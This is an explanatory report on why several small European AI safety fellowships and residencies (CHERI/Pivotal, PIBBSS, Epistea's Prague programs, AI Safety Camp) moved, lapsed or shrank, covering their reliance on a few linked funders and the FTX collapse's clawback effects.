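# Why small European AI safety programs stopped or moved: funding shocks, organizer exhaustion and centralization

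## The programs and what became of them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either by pursuing goals their makers never intended or through people misusing them. Few universities teach the subject, so many newcomers enter the field through short programs in which they spend a few months on one research question, usually guided by someone already in the field. Running such programs is a form of field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training or connecting them.

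Several small AI safety programs ran in continental Europe between 2021 and 2023, mostly in Switzerland and the Czech Republic. Their organizers came largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, and from the overlapping rationalist community, which values clear reasoning and took an early interest in the dangers of AI. Most of the programs were fellowships, in which participants did research with a mentor for weeks or months, usually on a stipend. One was a residency, which offered people with their own projects a stay at a shared workplace with housing, a desk or a stipend. By late 2026 the Swiss fellowship had moved to London, a formerly in-person camp had moved online, and the Prague residency appeared inactive, with no known announcement that it had ended.

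### The funders

Grants from philanthropists covered most of the costs, and four grantmakers matter here. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of AI safety field-building in this period. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the crypto exchange FTX from February 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations, made many small AI safety grants from 2017 on, and announced its closure in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has several evaluators rank applicants and mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. These sources overlapped. *July 2021*, an LTFF grant report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, states that the LTFF had received money from Tallinn through the SFF.

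### The Swiss summer fellowship

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, or CHERI, ran a summer program for people who wanted to try research on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 grants included money for the first edition, a six-week program for Swiss students. Demand was higher than the organizers expected, and they opened the program to applicants from elsewhere in Europe.

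By 2023 the fellowship lasted eight weeks, from July 3 to August 27, in Geneva. CHERI (2023) offered fellows a mentor, a $5,500 stipend (close to $3,000 a month), free accommodation, help with travel costs, and a desk in a shared office with access to the UN library. Applicants had to be students or recent graduates, in any discipline. The organizers had close ties to policy organizations in the city, so they particularly wanted people interested in governance, but they also expected to take several fellows working on technical questions.

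In April 2024 CHERI became Pivotal Research and moved its summer fellowship from Switzerland to London. It advertised the fourth fellowship there for nine weeks, from July 1 to August 30. In reply to a reader's question, Pivotal Research (2024) said that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organization, mainly because Switzerland's network in the field was small. The leadership changed at the same time. Naomi Nederlof, the director of CHERI, became an adviser, and Tobias Häberli, who had directed the program, became co-director with Tilman Räuker, previously a research manager at another fellowship, ERA.

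The fellowship grew after it moved. CHERI had run one cohort a year, but the forum page *Pivotal Research* includes announcements for two in 2025. When recruiting for summer 2026, Pivotal Research (2026) counted seven cohorts and 129 alumni, planned for about 25 fellows, and put its usual acceptance rate at around 3%. By then, fellows with strong projects could get up to six more months of money, mentorship and office space. Tobias H later advertised a longer edition, with 15 weeks of funded AI safety research in London starting on January 18.

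### The PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) sought newcomers to AI safety who had graduate-level research experience in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy or economics. Its organizers hoped that knowledge from these fields about intelligent behavior in brains, species and societies would help people understand AI.

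The first PIBBSS fellowship ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Before it began, fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. During the fellowship they received $3,000 a month and help with travel and housing, and they attended regular talks, check-ins and two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague. Working from the shared office in Prague was optional, and some fellows used the travel money to visit their mentors instead. At least in its first year, PIBBSS therefore did not depend on one city the way CHERI depended on Geneva.

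PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of that summer's 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the program had made a real difference to 12 of them, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Of the 10 mentors who answered a survey, 8 said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organizers were assessing their own program only months after it ended, so the figures give little indication of who stayed in the field. They acknowledged that the main weakness was that too little of the research had reached a form other people could read. They thought the fellowship was worth repeating and had applied for funding to run it again in 2023.

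On paper, PIBBSS began as a Swiss project. The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 grants include one for the first fellowship under the name "EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship". CHERI had also started as a project of EA Switzerland, the national effective altruism organization. PIBBSS later received support from Epistea, the Prague organization behind the residency. The programs had separate names and applicants but shared administrators, so they were less independent of one another than a list of them suggests.

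### Prague Fall Season and the Epistea Residency

Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 for research and education in rationality. They ran one experimental workshop on group rationality that summer and planned a series of rationality workshops for 2020, but the pandemic put those on hold and most of the original staff moved on to other projects. In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, a registered organization that receives and administers grants for a project with no legal entity of its own. She and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea as one, under her leadership. After the relaunch, Epistea described itself as running some projects and supplying others with staff, operations or fiscal sponsorship. Besides PIBBSS, it supported the Human-aligned AI Summer School and a Prague research group on the alignment of complex systems.

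Its best-known project was Prague Fall Season. Most of the team had organized EAGxPrague, an effective altruism (EA) conference in May 2022, and they regretted that everyone had been in town for only a weekend, so they invited people back for the autumn. In *Announcing the Prague Fall Season*, they called the city a "second-tier EA Hub". By their count, about 20 people in Prague worked full-time for EA organizations and about a hundred belonged to the wider community. They hoped to add 30 to 60 people for longer stays and a few hundred short-term visitors. They argued that Prague was cheaper than London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and easier to enter for many people who struggled to get British or American visas.

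One reader of the announcement questioned the need for another hub, worrying that funders might end up paying several cities to compete for the same people, and suggested giving places first to people who had no hub of their own. Someone replied that Prague already had a community, with a coworking space since about 2017, and that a movement concentrated in one country would suffer more if effective altruism became a target in American political fights. Another commenter, who led a small group far from any hub, had applied with no plan to settle in Prague and wanted only some time among like-minded people, a purpose well suited to a season's stay.

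The residency lasted up to three months between September and November 2022. Epistea promised residents a stipend, their travel and housing costs, a desk, and a retreat outside the city. The desks were in Fixed Point, a house in the Vinohrady district. The house had up to 50 workstations, a large event room and a guesthouse with 10 beds, according to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023). Residents worked on AI safety as well as animal welfare, forecasting, pandemic preparedness and other topics.

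Epistea (2023) reported 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors for that first season. *A New Model for Global Community Building*, a set of notes on a talk Kotíková gave in Berlin in 2023, gives 27 residents, who stayed for 9.2 weeks on average. The visitor figure may include people who came for four workshops held in the country that autumn by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organization that teaches reasoning techniques. *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025) confirms that the workshops overlapped with the season, and the notes on Kotíková's talk put their attendance at 137. If Epistea counted those people, a good part of its 300 visitors came for a few days of classes.

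Epistea redesigned the residency for 2023. It was to run from September 18 to November 25, with 20 to 30 people in teams of three to five, each giving at least 20 hours a week to a project. The theme narrowed to rationality and how people reason in groups. Epistea (2023) compared the program with PIBBSS and distinguished it from programs that dealt with AI alignment directly, though projects could also contribute to alignment. The organizers were still seeking money for salaries, housing aid and a small stipend while they took applications. Fixed Point, meanwhile, was moving from subsidized desks to paid membership at 880 euros a month, with discounts for those who could not afford it.

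### A camp and a summer school

AI Safety Camp began with in-person camps in Europe and then moved online, so its organizers no longer had to pay for beds and a venue. It still had a presence in Europe, and the notes on Kotíková's talk list it among the events of the 2022 season in Prague.

The Human-aligned AI Summer School, also in Prague, is the shortest of these programs. It lasts a few days and, unlike a fellowship or residency, doesn't require participants to move to Prague or live on a stipend. PIBBSS scheduled its second retreat next to the 2022 school so that fellows could attend both. According to Longterm Wiki's *Organizing the fifth Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS)*, a third-party record of grants, the LTFF later gave Epistea money for a fifth edition, a four-day conference for 120 participants, six times the size of the first PIBBSS cohort.

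### Four kinds of discontinuation

It is easy to say that these programs "closed", and for most of them it would be wrong. Discontinuation can mean any of four outcomes:

- A program ended if its organizers stopped it for good.
- It paused if they skipped one or more editions and meant to resume.
- It shrank if it went on with fewer participants, less time or less support for each person.
- It left its original place if it went on in another city or online.

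A program can do more than one of these. The Swiss fellowship, for example, left Geneva in 2024 but still grew.

What happened to Prague Fall Season is less clear. The last known notices about it date from 2023 and describe plans, not results. According to Prague Fall Season (2023), the organizers were preparing to welcome 30 residents, but they had no discretionary money to support short-term visitors and were still asking for donations. The planned number of residents was slightly higher than in 2022. There is no known announcement of a 2024, 2025 or 2026 edition of the season or the residency, or that either had ended. Epistea's forum profile lists Fixed Point and Prague Fall Season as its operations, but the profile is undated and organizations often leave such profiles untouched for years, so it is weak evidence that anything ran after 2023. Most likely, both the season and the residency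 lapsed after 2023, but it is unknown whether Epistea meant to end them or only to pause them.

The table lists the latest known edition of each program. Where the evidence ends before 2026, the table gives the date of the latest evidence alongside the outcome.

| Program | Original place | Latest known edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI fellowship, now the Pivotal Research Fellowship | Switzerland | Summer 2026, London; another advertised to start on January 18 | Left its original place in 2024, then grew |
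| PIBBSS fellowship | No single base; optional office in Prague | Summer 2022; organizers sought money for 2023 | No discontinuation as of the organizers' review of 2022 |
| Prague Fall Season | Prague | Autumn 2023, as planned | Apparently lapsed; ended or paused, with no known announcement |
| Epistea Residency | Prague | September to November 2023, as planned | Apparently lapsed; ended or paused, with no known announcement |
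| AI Safety Camp | In-person camps in Europe | Event in Prague, autumn 2022 | Left its original place by going online |
| Human-aligned AI Summer School | Prague | Fifth edition, known from a grant | No known discontinuation |

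## Dependence on a few funders

CHERI and PIBBSS paid their fellows and charged them nothing, so they needed grants before each summer's program could start. Nearly all their publicly recorded funding came from the LTFF, Open Philanthropy and the SFF. If one of these funders refused a grant or changed its priorities, that summer's program could be at risk.

### How a season was paid for

CHERI's first summer is an example of the cycle. In early 2021, Naomi Nederlof applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money to start the program. Some advisers had agreed to supervise students, but the program still needed more. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the fund, evaluated the application. In the fund's May 2021 report, he called the grant fairly safe because the Geneva group had run events without notable problems, but also risky because it was unclear how many promising students at Swiss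 universities would not be attending other competitive summer programs. The fund granted $34,064 to help pay stipends for up to 10 students.

That money covered one edition and left little room for changes. When other summer programs ran out of places, they referred four more students to CHERI, which told the students it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The LTFF then added $11,094. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought unpaid students in the group could create an unhealthy dynamic, according to a July 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues.

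CHERI had to apply again for the next summer. The LTFF decided on its $134,532 grant for 2022 stipends in May 2022. Open Philanthropy's support for the 2023 fellowship dates from May 2023, and the fellowship opened on July 3, at most nine weeks later. Organizers may have heard informally before the recorded dates, but they must have done much of their planning without knowing whether they had the money.

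The LTFF often responded to applications quickly. Its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023. The bigger problem was that research takes longer than a year to show results. One project from the first PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022, appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024, by which time PIBBSS had needed money for two more summers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, began work on legal liability for AI harms as a fellow in 2023 and published it in 2024.

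Organizers therefore had to make their case with earlier and weaker evidence, such as who had agreed to mentor and what participants said in surveys. PIBBSS did try to learn quickly. It wrote a long internal report on its 2023 fellowship that September and accepted applications for the next one until February 4, 2024. It later reviewed the 2024 fellowship in a post that also invited applications for 2025.

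PIBBSS still had to pay its staff between summers, and it estimated that about $20,000 would fund one more month of operation. Its head of operations wrote in a forum appeal that its money would run out in about six months. A donor could fund an extra fellow for roughly another $20,000, but only if PIBBSS first found money for its fixed costs. Gavin Leech, a donor who had volunteered on its admissions team, understood that it usually had less than a year of funding, even though its research might take much longer to produce results.

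### The grant record

The table lists the known grants to the two programs in order.

| Date | Program | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | CHERI | LTFF | $34,064 | First summer program |
| July 2021 | CHERI | LTFF | $11,094 | Four more students |
| December 2021 | PIBBSS | LTFF | $305,000 | First fellowship |
| May 2022 | CHERI | LTFF | $134,532 | Stipends for 2022 |
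| June 2022 | PIBBSS | LTFF | $180,200 | More fellows than planned, and a local residency |
| March 2023 | PIBBSS | LTFF | $100,000 | Six more fellows |
| March 2023 | PIBBSS | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship |
| May 2023 | CHERI | Open Philanthropy | $286,500 in two grants | Summer fellowship |
| Second half of 2023 | PIBBSS | SFF | $186,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Pivotal (formerly CHERI) | Open Philanthropy | CHF 354,860, about $395,608 | Summer fellowship |
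| From 2024 | PIBBSS | Donors on Manifund | About $51,000 | General programs |
| April 2025 | PIBBSS | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 in three grants | Summer fellowship |
| 2025 | PIBBSS | SFF | $20,000, plus a matching pledge of $994,000 | Not specified |

CHERI's publicly known grants came from a single funder in each year from 2021 to 2024. The LTFF funded it in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy then made two grants in 2023 and a larger one in 2024, the year the fellowship moved to London.

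PIBBSS also started with the Long-Term Future Fund as its only funder. The fund's two grants for the 2022 fellowship totaled $485,200, or about $24,000 for each of 20 fellows, though part of the second grant was for a residency. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the first grant, recommended it mainly because strong mentors wanted to take part. He worried that people recruited from other disciplines might not stay in AI safety, and the fund made the grant partly to find out whether they would.

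PIBBSS had two funders in 2023, with Open Philanthropy paying for a summer fellowship and the LTFF for six more places. Open Philanthropy seems to have skipped the following year. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), the entry for Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants, lists March 2023 as the date of its previous support. The 2024 fellowship still went ahead, most likely paid for at least in part by the general support that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) had recommended a few months earlier. If so, another funder kept the program going when Open Philanthropy did not pay, although PIBBSS may also have had money left over or private donors.

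In 2025 PIBBSS drew on both again. The SFF's contribution that year was mostly a promise to match other people's donations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)*.

The table is incomplete. Funders rarely publish refusals or the amounts applicants asked for, and neither program's full budget is public. Any private donations or FTX Future Fund money would also be missing. The LTFF let recipients opt out of public reporting, and between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of them did so, with grants totaling $1.41 million.

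Funders also supported people and organizations connected to the programs. For example, the LTFF gave one PIBBSS fellow $2,500 for a computer, and Open Philanthropy gave EA Switzerland about $101,426 for a coworking space in Zurich. So the programs may have depended on these funders more than is apparent from their own grants.

### What a second funder is worth

A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows why the number of funders matters, and why other factors matter too.

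Suppose a program has to renew its funding every year, and its only funder says yes 80% of the time. Its chance of surviving three renewals is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If a second funder also says yes 80% of the time, decides independently and could pay for the whole program alone, the program closes only if both refuse in the same year. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the chance of surviving three renewals rises to 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 88%.

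If the two funders always make the same decision, the second adds no protection, and the program's chance of surviving three renewals falls back to 51%. Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. Suppose that when one funder refuses, the other also refuses 60% of the time. Both then refuse in 12% of years, and the program has a 68% chance of surviving three renewals.

The calculation also assumes that either funder could pay for everything. If each covers half the budget and the program can't run without both, two independent funders are worse than one, because the chance that both renew three times is only 26%. PIBBSS probably fit neither case in 2023. The LTFF's grant was for six additional fellows, so without it the program would probably still have run, but with fewer fellows.

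### How closely the funders were linked

The LTFF and Open Philanthropy were closely tied when CHERI and PIBBSS began. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF, and wrote the report on the grant for CHERI's four extra students. So when CHERI replaced the LTFF with Open Philanthropy as a funder in 2023, it moved to an organization that had already been funding much of the LTFF's grantmaking.

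Sharing staff and money doesn't prove that the LTFF and Open Philanthropy made the same decisions. In her reports, Bergal warned applicants not to treat an LTFF acceptance or rejection as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would decide. Gooen raised the same issue in 2021 when evaluating a Stanford University program that Open Philanthropy already funded and wanted others to support too. Gooen pointed out that the LTFF could easily defer to Open Philanthropy's judgment, but that this would defeat the main purpose of having another funder.

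In the summer of 2023 EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, announced that it and Open Philanthropy would separate further. The chairs of the LTFF and of its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff and planned to step down as chairs. Open Philanthropy still offered, for six months, to add two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave the LTFF, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds had used the full amount by late December.

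Jaan Tallinn was a second common source of money. The LTFF received $675,000 from him in 2021. In the second half of 2023, the SFF recommended $186,000 of his money for PIBBSS and $564,000 for the LTFF. Lightspeed Grants, a separate process for which Tallinn was also the largest funder, recommended another $197,659 for the LTFF and $229,000 for Epistea. Tallinn was thus supporting PIBBSS as well as Epistea, which received grants for PIBBSS, and the LTFF, which also funded it.

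Tallinn's money passed through a process designed to protect minority opinions. In the 2023 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), six evaluators each estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then allocated the money in turns, following one evaluator's estimates at a time, so a project could win a grant with only one enthusiastic evaluator. The SFF therefore seems the most independent of the three, at least in how it chose projects.

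The funders also coordinated the size of their grants. The SFF took Lightspeed's amounts into account so that it wouldn't accidentally give too much to anyone who had applied to both. In 2021 the LTFF had arranged something similar for a new AI safety lab at Cambridge: if the SFF decided to support the lab, up to $120,000 of the SFF's money would go to the LTFF instead. Such arrangements make it harder for a program to win two full grants and save one for the next year, though they don't make funders reject the same applicants.

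The funders' similar priorities may have mattered as much as their small number. Ryan Kidd, who worked at a larger fellowship called MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, an online funding platform that lets selected people give away part of its budget. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) wrote that the main funders of technical AI safety had moved toward applied research, and that PIBBSS would benefit from more varied sources of funding. Kidd feared that PIBBSS was already moving toward more mainstream work, which might bring in more money but would leave unusual ideas without a program to support them. This was one well-placed person's impression, and the shift did not stop Open Philanthropy from giving PIBBSS much larger grants the next year.

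Nobody can calculate from this how often the funders would have refused the same program, because they did not publish their refusals. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy were probably not fully independent before their separation, when Open Philanthropy supplied almost half of the LTFF's money.

### Why there were few alternatives

Charging tuition would have defeated much of the programs' purpose. They wanted to draw people away from other studies or jobs, and many of those people could not have spent a summer on unpaid research, let alone paid tuition. PIBBSS fellows in particular often had an academic career to return to.

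A university can give a program rooms, administrators and a steady supply of students. CHERI and PIBBSS were not part of a university, so they could not count on a university budget. But Gooen observed that universities tend not to pay for many useful things, and that the most prestigious ones sometimes have the strictest rules. The Stanford program got around this by receiving its LTFF grant through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles such spending for university groups.

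Funding foreign programs also creates extra legal work for American donors. A US private foundation can usually establish that a foreign organization is equivalent to an American public charity, which involves examining its legal documents and finances. Or it can exercise "expenditure responsibility", which requires it to investigate the organization, sign an agreement on how the organization may use the money, collect reports on its spending and tell the tax authorities about the grant. A foundation that does neither generally owes a tax on the grant.

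Open Philanthropy made grants in Switzerland, in Swiss francs, despite these rules. But much of the paperwork is the same for small and large grants, so new programs with modest budgets are an unattractive place for American foundations to start.

A fiscal sponsor can take over part of this burden, pay the project's bills and keep its accounts. Epistea was the receiving charity for the SFF's grant to PIBBSS in 2023. It also handled travel, accommodation and visa applications, which are important for a program with fellows from several countries.

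Epistea, the sponsor, also had money problems. In May 2023 it had four full-time staff and four contractors but no institutional funding, according to its *Announcing a new organization*. It relied on project grants and on fees from the projects it supported. If a few of those projects lost their grants, Epistea would lose income too and could offer less help to the rest. Tallinn's $229,000 later that year was for general support, so Epistea could spend it on the organization itself.

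Small donors could not easily replace the large funders. On Manifund, PIBBSS asked for $3 million to cover 18 months of operations, an average of seven technical staff and a fellowship with 20 fellows. Its smallest budget, for 12 months and 10 fellows, was $1.2 million. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS* says the organization received about $51,000 there, about 4% of the smallest budget. At $20,000 a month, that would extend its runway by two and a half months.

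Public research grants were a poor fit for different reasons. They typically go to researchers at universities or other recognized institutions for multi-year projects on a defined topic. The organizers of a summer fellowship have to apply for money before the fellows have chosen their topics, and sometimes before selecting the fellows. The timing is also difficult, because Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, normally allows up to eight months between the proposal deadline and a signed grant agreement. Switzerland also lacked full access to that program from 2021 to 2024. It is unclear whether CHERI or PIBBSS ever applied for public money, so these obstacles can explain only why such grants were unlikely.

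### The case for a few large funders

Concentrated funding had advantages for programs this new. CHERI got its first grant before it had a track record or all of its advisers. PIBBSS got $305,000 to test whether people from other disciplines would stay in the field. A funder that already knew AI safety could judge the mentors and take the risk, whereas a general foundation would have had to learn the subject first. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes its first decade as a time of learning about grantmaking and building expertise.

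Evaluating grants also takes a lot of time, and small grants take more per dollar. Gooen estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate and a $4 million project more than 60, which makes the small project about 33 times as much work per dollar. Paying for only part of a project saves little of that time, so two funders who split a grant and each investigate it properly do nearly twice the work. Organizers also have to write more applications and reports when funders split a grant.

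More donors do not necessarily bring more independent judgment. Kidd admitted not really knowing how to evaluate the speculative research that PIBBSS supported, and gave only the minimum the project needed to go ahead, partly to give other donors time to consider it. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund, generally deferring to Kidd's reasoning. Both were open about this, and the approach was sensible for a small grant, but it added little new scrutiny.

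A fund that specializes in small, early grants can also move quickly. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched when it announced the LTFF's closure, promises to make fast grants to young projects and to tolerate failure.

A funder can keep these advantages while paying for more than one summer at a time. PIBBSS asked for 18 months of funding on Manifund. One large funder that knew PIBBSS well could have agreed to this more easily than dozens of small donors could, and would have had longer to see what the fellows produced before deciding whether to fund it again.

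## How the FTX collapse reached European programs

There is no known grant from the FTX Future Fund to CHERI or PIBBSS, so the fund's collapse in November 2022 probably didn't take money away from either fellowship directly. AI Safety Camp, however, had received FTX money and still had much of it in the bank, but its organizers stopped spending it in case a court ordered them to give it back. Other European projects may have lost promised grants or given up plans, though the evidence for that is weaker.

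### How the Future Fund gave away money

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, publicly launched its Future Fund in late February 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) records 262 grants and investments after four months, worth about $132 million.

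The fund's staff chose 25 of these themselves, and those received the largest share of the money, $73 million. In an open call, applicants submitted more than 1,700 proposals in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69, about 4%. The other 168 were regrants, for which the fund delegated part of its budget to other people and let them choose the recipients. More than 100 of these regrantors each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours.

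Regranting could get money to a small program unusually quickly. The LTFF typically took about a month to answer, although the two times aren't fully comparable, because a regrantor had already picked the project before the 72 hours began. Regrantors could also support local projects that the staff had never heard of. Beckstead and colleagues thought they would otherwise have missed most of the regrants.

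The 41 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million, or 83% of the total, while 119 grants of less than $50,000 shared about $2 million. Across all sizes, 76 grants totaling $20 million were for work on AI.

The fund was also still testing ways of giving, which was its main aim for 2022. Regranting was a trial that would run until about October, when the staff would decide whether to continue it. They had no plans for another open call in the next couple of months because the first had taken so much of their time. An organizer who received a regrant that summer couldn't have counted on a second one even if FTX had stayed in business.

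By September 1 the fund had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune. On November 10, as FTX was failing to pay back its customers, the fund's team resigned. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

### Who received money in Europe

The fund published many of its grants and regrants on its website. The table lists the ones most relevant to AI safety and related work in continental Europe.

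| Recipient | Place | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Online and in person | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries; costs of a physical camp |
| Apart Research | Denmark | $95,000 | Starting an AI safety organization |
| Effective altruism office | Zurich | $52,000 | Rent and furniture for a year |
| EffiSciences | France | $135,000 | Interesting students and academics in AI safety and other global problems |
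| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | Sweden | $380,000 | Research, supervision and outreach on existential risk and AI |
| Confido Institute | Czech Republic | $190,000 | A forecasting app and educational programs |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | $820,000 | Policy work with the United Nations |

These seven awards total about $1.96 million. Only some were for field-building, and AI Safety Camp is the only recipient among the small programs this report covers. Its grant was large for a small program, at more than twice what CHERI received from the LTFF for its 2022 stipends.

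There is no sign that the Zurich office's finances affected CHERI's fellowship in Geneva. The loss of the Zurich money could have affected CHERI indirectly, since CHERI had started as a project of EA Switzerland, but Open Philanthropy also paid for a coworking space in Zurich, possibly the same office.

### Promised grants that never arrived

In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They apologized to grantees for the painful position this left them in and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. The letter named no grantees.

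No European AI safety program is publicly known to have lost a promised Future Fund grant. Some probably did, given how many projects the fund supported, but organizers had little reason to announce it. If a planned program never opened, outsiders would not have known about it. The published list of grants doesn't show which programs lost money, because it gives the size of each award but not how much the fund had paid.

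The amount of money involved is also hard to estimate. In its June update, the fund expected to make about $25 million in further grants soon, with some details still open. It had set aside more than $100 million for regrants. Regrantors had used about $31 million of that by mid-June, leaving roughly $70 million, most of it not yet promised to anyone. An organizer talking to a regrantor in October might have had good reason to expect a grant, but had no claim to one when the fund closed.

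A fellowship that had already accepted people when an expected grant fell through would have to find other money or send them away, while organizers who were only hoping for a grant could drop the idea with little disruption. Nothing known about the European programs shows that any of them had accepted people and then lost an expected grant in November 2022.

### Why money in the bank was not safe

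Recipients who had already received their money faced a different risk, called a clawback. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate (the legal body that gathers what is left for creditors) can demand the return of certain payments the company made beforehand, so that the money is available to everyone the company owed.

US bankruptcy law allows the estate to recover money that the company paid out in the two years before the filing in order to cheat its creditors. The estate can also recover payments from that period that the company made while insolvent without getting roughly equal value in return, even if neither side had bad intent. Charitable grants are easy to recover under this second rule because the donor usually receives nothing that could help pay its debts. The law protects many ordinary donations by individuals from this rule, but not donations by companies.

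The Future Fund had launched less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so all its grants fell within the two-year clawback period. A recipient who had accepted a payment in good faith could keep it only to the extent that they had given the company value in return. AI Safety Camp could say that it had given its participants valuable training, but it would have been harder to argue that FTX had received anything. Even if a recipient had already spent the money, the estate could still sue for the same amount.

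Recipients had some protection. Many grants seem to have come through a nonprofit that was not bankrupt, so the estate might have had to trace the money back to a bankrupt FTX company before it could recover anything. Suing a foreign charity over a small grant could also have cost the estate more than it recovered.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, until November 2024. It could have asked for more time but apparently didn't. A letter demanding repayment did not extend the deadline. Once the deadline passed, a recipient was probably safe under US law unless the estate had already sued or the recipient had signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while the two sides negotiate.

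Recipients outside the United States could be less certain about the deadline. One grantee in New Zealand noted that the estate might try to use local law, which allowed six years, but thought FTX's lawyers were unlikely to do so over a fairly small grant. Someone else doubted that the recipient's country affected the deadline. European grantees faced the same uncertainty and might have needed to pay a local lawyer to resolve it.

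Two years of legal uncertainty is a nuisance for a large foundation, but it made a grant almost useless to a program that raised money one edition at a time, because the program couldn't spend the money during those years.

### AI Safety Camp's frozen $255,000

AI Safety Camp set aside $255,000 to cover a possible clawback. If all of that money came from its published $290,000 Future Fund grant, the camp had set aside 88% of the grant.

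The frozen money would have covered about 81% of a normal online edition of the camp. The organizers later estimated the cost of such an edition at $313,000, with $185,000 for participants' stipends, $126,000 for three organizers over six months and $2,000 for software. The same money could have paid for more than four minimal editions, each costing $58,000, with two organizers paid for four months and no stipends.

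The camp's main loss was staff. It budgeted $7,000 a month for each organizer, or $252,000 a year for three, almost exactly the amount it had frozen. In June 2023 the organizers had to suspend a year of salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, decided to run the next edition as volunteers.

The camp still had $99,000 from the SFF, but only for stipends, so it could pay some participants but not its organizers. This made the freeze more damaging than the total suggests. Together, the frozen money and the SFF grant would have covered a normal edition with $41,000 left over.

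The camp did not shrink immediately. Its ninth edition, in early 2024, had about 150 participants, and applications to join its teams stayed at around 220 a year from 2022 to 2024. But the volunteers had less time to examine proposed projects. They turned down a third of the proposals in one area and a fifth in the other, and said they would have liked to question project leaders more closely. The collapse therefore hurt the camp's staffing and perhaps its quality.

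The freeze may also have helped keep the camp online. The Future Fund's grant was partly for a physical camp, and the organizers later said they might bring back the in-person version if they raised enough money. They also considered that the online format let people take part from their own time zone alongside a job or degree, and they were waiting for an outside evaluation that would compare the two formats.

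Freezing so much of the money was a reasonable precaution in late 2022. Nobody knew which grantees the estate would pursue, and if the camp had spent the money and then lost in court, it could have owed the equivalent of several years of minimal budgets, with no way to pay. In hindsight, the precaution looks more harmful. It is unclear whether the estate ever made a claim against the camp, and there is no known account of whether the organizers eventually spent, returned or gave away the $255,000. Even if the November 2024 deadline freed all of it, that was about a year and a half too late for the staff whose pay had stopped.

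Other funders could have solved the problem by lending or granting the camp the same amount until its legal position was clear. In early 2023, the camp asked Open Philanthropy for a grant to replace the FTX money and didn't get it. By its ninth edition, the camp was publicly appealing for donations to run a tenth.

### Plans made while money seemed plentiful

The FTX collapse led the organizers of a planned shared house in Berlin to halt the project, even though it had never received FTX money. They already had some funding, but a fall in crypto prices earlier in 2022 left them with enough for only a modest version, with about 8 to 10 bedrooms. Partly for that reason, they postponed the launch that summer and planned to apply for more money. After FTX collapsed, they decided that the community should use its money to sustain existing projects instead of starting ambitious new ones.

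The house was not an AI safety program, and its organizers had reasons to stop besides FTX. They wanted to see how another group house in Berlin progressed first, for example. But the order of events is unusually clear. Crypto losses had shrunk the plan months before the bankruptcy, and the bankruptcy then persuaded the organizers not to ask for the missing money.

The organizers of Prague Fall Season decided in May 2022, when the Future Fund was giving money away quickly, to open that September. According to *A New Model for Global Community Building*, they knew the schedule was tight but preferred an imperfect start to waiting another year and a half. They were launching Epistea, the season and the Fixed Point building at once. FTX collapsed during the season's last weeks, and money was short the next year.

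However, no known evidence shows that they had budgeted for FTX money. The season went ahead, and when Epistea began charging for desks at Fixed Point in 2023, it did not give FTX as a reason. Many new coworking spaces would start charging after a subsidized first year, whatever had happened to their donors.

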